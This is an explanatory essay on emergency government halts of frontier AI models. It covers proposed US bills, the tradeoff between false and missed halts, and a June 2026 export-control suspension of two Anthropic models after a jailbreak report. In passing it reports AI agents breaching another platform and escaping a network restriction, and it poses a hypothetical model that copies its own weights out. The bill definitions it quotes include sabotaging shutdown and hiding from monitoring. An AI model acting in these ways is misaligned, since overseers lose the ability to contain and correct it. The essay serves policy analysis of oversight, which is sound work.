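# Who must be persuaded before an emergency AI halt when experts disagree

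## What an emergency AI halt is and what has to be decided

An emergency AI halt is a binding government order that stops or restricts the training, release or internal use of an AI model before the company that built it has had a hearing. It applies mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Laws usually identify these by the computing power used to train them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill still before Congress, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations.

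An emergency halt is hard to decide on when equally qualified experts disagree about whether a model is about to cause a disaster and an answer is due by tomorrow. If every specialist agreed that it was, it would matter little who made the decision. Because they may not, lawmakers have to settle in advance whose agreement will be enough.

### What a halt can reach

A halt can apply to training, the stage at which a developer adjusts the millions or billions of numbers (the weights) that determine how a model behaves. Stopping training leaves expensive chips idle and a model half-finished, but at first it hurts hardly anyone outside the company. A halt can also apply to release, or deployment, in which case customers lose a working product.

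Internal use, in which the developer's own staff and software run a model that outsiders cannot get, is easier to overlook. The incident behind much of the present debate involved internal use. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which people share AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the breach began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, with a model the company had not released. An order that covered only public release would not have applied to that model. The FRONTIER Act would cover training, release and internal use, whereas the measures listed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would shut down a running system or cut off access to it.

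A halt order could cover only one group of users or one kind of task, or last only until the developer installs a particular safeguard. A halt works best while the model is still on the developer's own machines. Once the weights are public, anybody with a copy and enough hardware can keep running it. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point pointed out in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI already runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, and "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

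Under ordinary licensing, a company applies first and waits. The regulator can take months and hear objections, and the applicant has to show that the product is safe. In an emergency, the model is already in training or in use, the government has to justify stopping it, and the full argument comes after the order. A deadlock among experts therefore tends to keep a model off the market under licensing but leave it running under an emergency power.

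### Five jobs, often confused

Public arguments about an "off switch" often fail to distinguish five jobs: raising the alarm, advising, deciding, vetoing and reviewing afterwards. A hypothetical case shows how they differ. On a Friday night, an outside auditor testing an unreleased model finds that the model has copied part of its weights to a server the developer does not control.

The auditor's job is to raise the alarm, which requires access to the model and a duty to speak up, but no power over the developer. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, a draft bill that the AI developer Anthropic has circulated sets the same deadline. Because a warning disrupts little, the threshold for issuing one can be well below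 the threshold for an order. A forum commentary on the FRONTIER Act, *Congress moves at tech pace*, observes this gap in the bill, where three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require no harm to anyone, while the government could act only on large events.

Next, a government laboratory advises by reading the logs over the weekend and reporting what it thinks happened and how sure it is. Then somebody decides whether to sign an order that makes it unlawful for the developer to continue. The law may give another person a veto, in which case the order takes effect only if both sign. Afterwards, a court or a hearing officer reviews the order, with more time and usually more evidence, and upholds it or strikes it down.

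The same institution can have different roles. Judges normally review decisions that others have made, but under Anthropic's draft bill a judge would make the decision. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Commerce officials who were convinced of an imminent risk would still have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

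People confuse advice and veto more than any other pair, and in a statute the difference can depend on whether the text says "consultation" or "concurrence." In the Friday-night case, suppose the Secretary wants to sign but the laboratory's director thinks the copying was an accident caused by a badly configured test. If the law requires consultation, the Secretary must ask for the director's view and consider it, but may then sign anyway. If the law requires concurrence, the director's refusal prevents the halt.

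If the director is on a long flight and nobody can reach her, a genuine attempt to ask her may satisfy a consultation requirement, depending on the wording, but a concurrence requirement would prevent the halt until she lands. Concurrence also gives the developer's lawyers two people they could try to talk out of the order, instead of one.

A veto can also come after a halt has begun. Some emergency laws let one official act alone for a short time, but the order then lapses unless another body approves it, which is called ratification. The second body can end a halt but cannot prevent one, so it is a much weaker obstacle to starting a halt than to extending it past the initial period.

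### What the experts are disagreeing about

Experts may disagree about what a test showed, what will happen next, or how much risk is acceptable. A decision-maker who cannot tell which of these is in dispute will ask for the wrong kind of help.

In the invented case, the dispute over the test is about whether the model really got out or whether an engineer had left a connection open and told it to make backups. This question about the past has an answer, and investigators can look for it by pulling the logs, repeating the test with the connection closed, or bringing in a second laboratory. But a proper repeat may take a week.

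Even if everyone accepts from the logs that the model copied itself without instruction, specialists can still disagree about what it will do next. One thinks the behaviour was a fluke of a single test, while another expects it to recur as soon as the model has access to a real network. The logs can't resolve this disagreement because it is about something that hasn't happened yet. The decision-maker can get only a set of probabilities and some idea of how good each forecaster's record is.

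Some disagreements would remain even if experts had a perfect forecast. Two specialists might both put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent, and one would call that intolerable while the other thought it acceptable in exchange for faster medical research. A similar disagreement is already public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at 1 in 4, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). His company still builds frontier models, although he has called for a slower pace. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, cites the companies' own statements about catastrophe and compares the enterprise to Russian roulette. A better estimate of the odds would not necessarily make the two men agree.

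Expertise in machine learning helps people interpret test results, helps them less with forecasting, and doesn't obviously help them judge how much risk others should bear. Yet decision-makers face these questions mixed together, sometimes in a single legal phrase. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), auditors under the FRONTIER Act would check for "acceptable" risk mitigation, meaning enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To apply that standard, auditors would have to weigh benefits against deaths.

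Legislators' choice of trigger for a halt can change which dispute matters most. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an order only after an incident, so most of the argument would be about what happened. The FRONTIER Act also covers "impending" risk, which has to be forecast.

### False halts and missed halts

A wrong decision is either a false halt, which stops a model that was not dangerous, or a missed halt, which leaves a dangerous one running.

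Halting an AI model over a false alarm harms the people who rely on it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that workflows could break down overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable, and that a shutdown switch "triggered too aggressively or without clear standards" could cause economic harm. Smaller firms that depend on a single model would probably be hurt most.

A halt can be missed because of how a law is drafted, as well as through bad judgement. The AI Kill Switch Act counts only incidents outside structured testing, and it covers systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast therefore raises the question of whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. If it would not, an official could judge the evidence correctly and still have no authority under the bill to order a halt.

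Changing a halt rule to reduce either false halts or missed dangers usually increases the other. Suppose 100 alarms arrive over some years, 10 of them real, and each comes with a test score that is only a rough guide to danger. An official who halts at a low score might catch 9 of the 10 real dangers but also stop 30 harmless models. Requiring a higher score might cut the false halts to 5 but catch only 6 of the real dangers. Better tests can reduce both errors, but they take time to run, and a dangerous model keeps running in the meantime.

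Requiring more people to agree also makes false halts less likely and missed dangers more likely. Suppose two officials each have a 20 per cent chance of believing in a danger that does not exist and a 20 per cent chance of dismissing a real one, and that their mistakes are independent. If either can order a halt alone, they will miss 4 per cent of real dangers (0.2 × 0.2) but stop 36 per cent of harmless models (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If both must agree, they will stop only 4 per cent of harmless models but miss 36 per cent of real dangers. Real officials read the same test report and tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect would be smaller but in the same direction. The choice between consultation and concurrence is therefore partly a choice between more false halts and more missed dangers.

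If one is willing to measure the harm from a false halt and a missed halt on a single scale, decision theory gives a simple rule for how likely the danger must be to justify halting. Let F be the harm from a false halt, M the harm from a missed halt, and p the probability that the danger is real. Leaving the model running has an expected harm of p × M, and halting it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F. Halting has the lower expected harm when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a missed halt would be 99 times as bad as a false one, the official should halt the model whenever the probability of danger is above 1 per cent.

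If every alarm the official received had a 2 per cent chance of being real, the rule would require a halt each time, and on average 49 of every 50 halts would be mistakes. Each mistake would anger a developer. The one correct halt would also be hard to recognise, because a prevented disaster looks much like one that was never coming. The formula also leaves out a good deal, including the chance that a halt comes too late to help. But it explains the appeal of the provisional order, a short halt on preliminary evidence that lapses unless someone confirms it. A shorter halt makes F smaller, which justifies acting on weaker evidence.

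### The position in December 2026

For now, developers mostly decide for themselves whether to halt. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks part of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got past a network restriction during training. OpenAI stopped that run and, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models. In each case, the company judged the evidence itself and chose when to restart. The accord that six technology chiefs signed with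 President Trump in September is also voluntary, according to the Associated Press. The government did force a stop in June 2026, when export-control restrictions led Anthropic to suspend access to two models, but it did so without a law written for that purpose.

Several US bills would give the government such a power, but none had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act would give it to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Kill Switch bill was still in committee in late November. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. An attempt to rush a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, through the Senate had failed on 16 September.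 Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. On 4 December the Associated Press reported that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation.

There are four main candidates for making the decision. A single official, such as a cabinet secretary, could sign an order within the hour and would be personally accountable for it. A commission would need a majority vote, so no one member's alarm or complacency could decide the matter. An independent technical panel would give the binding decision to specialists whose jobs depended on neither the government in power nor the developers. Elected officials, such as a president or legislators, would make the decision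 themselves and defend it to voters.

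## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night, and Lutnick did not lift the last of his restrictions until 30 June. This was the first time the US government had forced a frontier model off the market, and Lutnick alone signed the order. He used export controls, but in practice the order was an emergency halt. Much of the story comes from unnamed officials and unnamed people close to the companies, who contradict one another.

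### The launch

Anthropic released the two models, which were the same model underneath, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had heavy safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations use the company's models to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic claimed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 can find and exploit such flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If that is right, the safeguards were the main thing preventing the public from using Fable 5 as a very capable hacking tool.

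The main safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a margin for error. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic says it warned at launch that no developer could prevent every jailbreak and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

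The government knew the launch was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had given notice several times and nobody objected. Anthropic says it had explicit approval. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complained afterwards that the company had failed to "honor" the 2 June executive order on AI security. The complaint is odd because the launch came only a week after the order, which told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. The agencies also had until August to create a formal process for assessing models.

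Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Defense Department then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic sued. Access to Mythos then became another source of trouble. Fortune reporters Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI* that the administration had approved 111 organisations to receive the model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Even so, Herrera and Nolan report, citing The Washington Post, that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles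 electronic intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale.

### From Amazon to the Treasury to Commerce

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 that week and found a way past its safeguards that got the model to identify software flaws. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat AI-driven hacking posed to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan, he also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including other companies' models.

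At least five companies besides Jassy's also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which did not name them. The coverage therefore does not show how many were Anthropic's competitors or whether any had its own evidence.

On Friday an official said the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. phone call in which the company was told to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

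It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). US export rules also treat access by a foreign national inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for everyone, including Americans.

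Lutnick had the legal authority to make the decision, but he may not have been the person who had to be persuaded. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president: David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser; Susie Wiles, the chief of staff; Bessent; several business leaders; and, apparently to a lesser extent, Lutnick. On that account, Lutnick signed after others had made up their minds.

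The government had its own office for testing frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of Lutnick's department. Its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and CAISI seems to have tested it a few days before the shutdown. But Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral to the decision and says its tests had little influence.

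Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that administers export controls, gave Congress a different impression when he testified in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that, when asked about Jassy, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had made that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. He may have been describing the usual division of labour more than what happened that week, since he added that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models in general. It remains unclear whether CAISI reached a conclusion about the Amazon report before Lutnick signed, and if so what it was. Kessler said plainly that no interagency review took place and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review applications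 for export licences, but Commerce can send an is-informed letter without their formal sign-off.

### Two accounts of the same Friday

Sacks gave the administration's version the next day in a post on X, which the Semafor editor Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Sacks said the government had learned of a jailbreak and told Anthropic. In his account, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that it was not a serious risk and refused to fix it, and the administration then reluctantly issued the controls. Other officials gave similar accounts anonymously. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access, and complained of a "lack of seriousness".

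Officials believed that the model underneath Fable 5 was more dangerous than anything else on the market. One of them told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. If the safeguards are the main protection, and the company first responds to a reported flaw by arguing that it doesn't matter, an official might reasonably worry about the next one, even if the Amazon finding was trivial.

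Anthropic responded on the night of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the letter had contained no details of the security concern and the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a report it believed was the basis for the order. It said the flaws the model had found were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no frontier developer could release anything by that standard. The company also denied, through a source close to it, that it had refused to resolve the issue.

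Both accounts say Amodei told the government that the jailbreak was not serious. They differ on whether he was declining to act or asking officials to show him what they were worried about, which could easily have sounded alike under a 90-minute deadline. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) relays Politico's reporting that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, which partly supports Sacks's account.

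The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the suspension. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic's spokesperson said that nobody at the White House had raised this in the conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. If that suspicion did influence officials, Anthropic spent Friday afternoon responding to only some of their concerns. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who thinks some limits on exporting frontier models may be warranted, said the administration's open hostility to the company raised questions about whether security was driving the decision. Sacks denied that the decision was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

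### The specialists' letter

On Sunday 14 June a group of security specialists published an open letter to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised it. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported just over 40 signatures that evening. Infosecurity Magazine counted 54 and SC Media 126. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported close to 150 by Tuesday.

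The signatories asked Lutnick to lift the controls and asked the government to use an open, scientific process to assess AI risks in future. They argued mainly that attackers could get Fable 5's capabilities elsewhere, while defenders had lost their best tool. They wrote that any secure coding assistant finds insecure code, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could all do what had alarmed the White House.

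This argument matters to the decision to halt because the harm from a missed halt is only the harm that a halt would have prevented. If an attacker who can't get help from Fable 5 can get the same help from GPT-5.5 ten minutes later, shutting down Fable 5 prevents very little harm, even if the attack would be terrible.

The value of the signatures as evidence is harder to judge. SC Media counted at least 26 current and former chief security officers and 21 chief executives among the signatories. These people know the subject, but many of them also defend networks for a living or sell products to those who do, so they had a direct interest in getting the model back. Engineers at Google and Nvidia signed too, which makes it difficult to dismiss the letter as the work of Anthropic's friends. But hardly any of the signatories had seen the Amazon report, so additional signatures did not provide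 more evidence about its contents. The signatories could, however, judge from daily use whether other models had similar abilities.

Katie Moussouris had read the paper, which Anthropic had sent her privately to ask what she thought. She runs the security company Luta Security, sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department and once helped renegotiate an international agreement on exports of hacking tools. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper, and that the researchers had got Fable 5 to do ordinary work that defenders need it for. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She had also signed the letter. Her reading deserves more weight than the signatures of people who had not seen the evidence, but she is only one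 person, and Anthropic, a party to the dispute, chose to give her the paper.

Anthropic's later tests mostly support what she said. The company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* that several less capable models could find the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, on a claim made against it, though outsiders with the report could repeat them.

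Some security professionals criticized the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who himself opposed the government's order, accused some signatories of playing down dangers in Mythos that they had earlier played up. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, wrote that the letter contradicted itself and that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway. They had a point, since the signatories called Mythos-class models "not uniquely good" at hacking, yet Anthropic advertises Mythos 5 as the best there is, and Stamos himself told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. The case for restoring Fable 5 with its safeguards on was much stronger than the case that the underlying model was not special.

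### How the suspension ended

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, and officials scheduled meetings for them with Commerce, the CIA and the president's science adviser. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Press reports said the government insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security specialists think no developer can currently build.

Two weeks into the suspension, Lutnick made a first concession in a letter of 26 June, which let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that his department had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands and that he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change the list "at any time", and adds that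 it was not clear how Anthropic had met the original concerns. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Oddly, the version with fewer safeguards returned first, though only to organisations the government had picked. A further letter on 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 users could return on 1 July.

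Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. She was wrong that it couldn't be fixed, at least for this technique, but right that a fix would weaken the model for defenders, because Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, share what it learned about jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. No such scale existed in June, so Amodei and the officials had no agreed measure when they disagreed over whether this one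 was serious.

CAISI finally took a visible part when its researchers tested the safeguards from before the order and their replacements. Anthropic reports that they found both "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, CAISI's finding does not explain why the models had to be suspended on 12 June and could return on 30 June. The public also knows of this finding only through the company whose product CAISI was testing. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer gives a more political reason for the end of the suspension, reporting that Wiles and Bessent, whom Jassy had called at the start, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

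On the evidence now public, the order looks like a false halt as a response to the jailbreak. No one outside government can judge whether the suspected Chinese access justified it.

### Speed, secrecy and a borrowed law

The suspension was impressively fast. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and the models were unavailable by Friday night, less than five hours after the order. If the danger had been real, that speed might have mattered a great deal, and an order that needed approval from several departments would probably have come later. One signature could also lift the order, although that took 18 days. The case gives some support to the argument for giving one official this power, but it also raises a concern about who reaches that official. A chief executive who already had a call scheduled was heard before the government's own testers had any noticeable influence.

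The secrecy was a separate choice. Lutnick could have signed just as quickly and attached the Amazon report, or a one-page finding on what his department thought the model could do. Anthropic could then have answered the charge, and the specialists could have argued about the evidence instead of guessing at it. Giving the decision to a commission would not have helped if its members had read the same file in secret. Members of Congress had no more information than the specialists. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reported that House members of both parties were asking for reasons within a week. In August, senators were still writing about process and transparency in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

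Secrecy also weakens the case against the order. The blogger thezvi, who defended Anthropic throughout, conceded in *The Once And Future Fable #2* that outsiders could not rule out a real problem until someone verified the technical claims, and warned against assuming that the company would be right next time.

Other faults came from Lutnick's use of export controls, which depend on who is using a thing and where. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer at Anthropic but left an American criminal free to use Fable 5. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. The Americans affected included the NSA, which had wanted emergency controls and was using the latest Mythos when they were imposed. A law made for AI models could have let Lutnick demand a better filter by a certain date, or suspend only the disputed capability.

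It is also doubtful that the letter was authorized by the law it relied on, which was written for other purposes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", since that law was never designed for a model that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, treating each of the model's answers as controlled technology would not fit the letter, because Lutnick restricted the models themselves and named no controlled items that their answers would help anyone make. The letter also raises a free-speech problem, because courts have sometimes protected published computer code. The bills that Congress took up later in the year would at least create a power designed for the purpose.

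Meanwhile, the order continued to influence companies that had never received such an order. On 26 June, after conversations with officials, OpenAI said it would at first limit three GPT-5.6 models to selected partners. It added that it did not want such reviews to become the norm. According to Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, Kessler presented the June restrictions to Congress as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

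## The case for a single official

Both the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) give one cabinet secretary the decision to order a halt. Others could warn, advise or review, but the secretary's signature would be enough to make a halt binding.

### Speed, responsibility and deadlock

The argument from speed is clearest in the invented Friday-night case, where a model copied part of its weights to an outside server. A halt that night might still catch the only stray copy. By Monday the copy may have spread to machines that no order can reach. Somebody has to wake the official, explain the logs and answer her questions, which might take two hours. Everyone else whose agreement the law requires will need the same briefing, have different questions and probably want to call a lawyer.

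Speed matters less when the danger develops slowly. If the worry is that customers will learn to misuse a model over several months, waiting a few days for a second opinion adds little risk and might prevent an unnecessary halt.

A lone official also can't claim that colleagues outvoted her, so Congress knows whom to summon and the President knows whom to dismiss. Knowing this should make her read the test report more carefully, though it could also make her too reluctant or too quick to order a halt, depending on which mistake she expects to be punished for.

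Another argument for a single official is that she can break a deadlock. Suppose two of five specialists want a halt, two oppose it and one wants another week of tests. If the law requires them to agree, the model keeps running. The official knows less about the model than any of the five, but if they disagree about how much risk the public should bear, she at least answers to somebody the public elected. Still, having one decision-maker only removes the deadlock between people, and she may put off the decision herself.

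### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed version of a single-official power, although its wording may change. On 19 November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, published a summary of an updated version and promised, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, that the full text would follow. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text had not been released by 29 November, and describes a change in how the bill treats stricter state laws. The details below come from the July 2026 text.

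Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model if the Secretary finds that its development, deployment or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", where imminent means present or impending. The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

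Even with a definition this long, the Secretary would have a lot to interpret. Suppose a model helps with a cyber weapon and a rival's public model would give the same help, roughly the situation specialists argued about in June. The developer could argue that the definition isn't met because the help is publicly available. But the bill's separate exclusion for public information applies only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model", which suggests that a rival's chatbot doesn't count. The Secretary would be the first to choose between these readings, possibly overnight.

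The finding must be in writing and include its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the department must first prepare a technical assessment that applies them. The Secretary can avoid the assessment by issuing a provisional order, which the bill allows without one, or by never publishing any methods, since section 8 doesn't require them. This seems backwards, because a Secretary who has published methods would face more paperwork in an emergency than one who hasn't.

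The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official whose office would license the private firms that audit developers. But the bill states that the Secretary can act without the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary also appoints the Under Secretary, which would make it harder for the Under Secretary to object. The bill provides for panels of outside experts too, but they only advise on licences for auditors. Outside experts have no guaranteed part in a halt, except that an auditor must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary.

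### The timetable of an order

Every halt under the bill would start as a provisional order, which takes effect when served and requires only a preliminary determination by the Secretary. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary can skip both steps but must explain why in writing when serving the order.

The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. The order lapses 7 days after the ruling if that seventh day falls before day 45. So a developer that applies on the day it receives the order should have a ruling by day 30, and by day 37 the provisional order ends or a final one has replaced it. A developer that waits until day 10 may have no ruling until day 40. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional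 order for the same conduct unless the facts are materially different.

A final order requires the full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it as often as necessary, for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding based on current facts each time. One provisional order and one final order could keep a model off for about 135 days before anyone had to review the evidence again. The developer can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its conditions or the danger has passed.

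An order can be partial. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer can't avoid it by renaming the model. Each day of violation could cost $10 million, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The hearing is an improvement on the unexplained letter Anthropic received in June. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary also makes the final ruling, even if a hearing officer conducts the hearing, so in effect the official who must be persuaded is the one defending the order. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims. After that, a federal court in Washington can review both, under a standard deferential to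 the government. A provisional order could run two and a half times as long as the 18-day June suspension without a judge considering whether the evidence supported it.

Congress would receive a copy of any order within three days. The public would wait longer, because the Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders.

### The clause that binds the President

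Section 8 would be the only way for any federal officer, "including the President", to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an officer issued an order on that ground any other way, developers could ignore it and could sue over it. The clause looks like a response to the use of export controls in June.

The clause applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is all or a substantial part of the reason for an action. An administration that said it was acting solely because of suspected foreign access to a model, for example, could argue that the clause didn't apply. The President can also dismiss a Secretary who won't sign. But the President could no longer bypass the Secretary by having another department act under an old statute, which would make it harder to obscure who was responsible.

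It also makes a missed halt more harmful. If the Secretary wrongly decides that a model is safe, no one else in the executive branch can stop it on this ground. A President who disagreed would have to persuade or replace the Secretary.

The bill's reporting rules make this worse. The Secretary must give written reasons for halting a model, lifting a halt or refusing to lift one. Section 8 does not require written reasons for declining to halt a model, even after an auditor has formally referred the danger, and it sets no deadline for responding to a referral. The twice-yearly reports to Congress must list orders issued, renewed, lifted or lapsed, but need not list warnings that led to no action. The bill therefore makes the Secretary accountable mostly for false halts, though accountability is supposed to be one of the main advantages of a single official. A duty to answer each referral in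 writing within a few days would take little work and would make the Secretary accountable for missed halts too.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act also gives the decision to one official, but with more advisers and a different trigger. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither would have a veto, but both would bring knowledge that Homeland Security may lack, since Commerce houses the government's AI testers and the intelligence director might know whether a foreign group was involved.

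An order requires a "covered incident". This could be unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, a much lower threshold than the FRONTIER Act's. Even if nobody dies, it could also be one of several kinds of loss of control, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its activity from monitoring systems, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The Straits Times' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers* describes such an incident in general terms as a risky action the developer did not intend.

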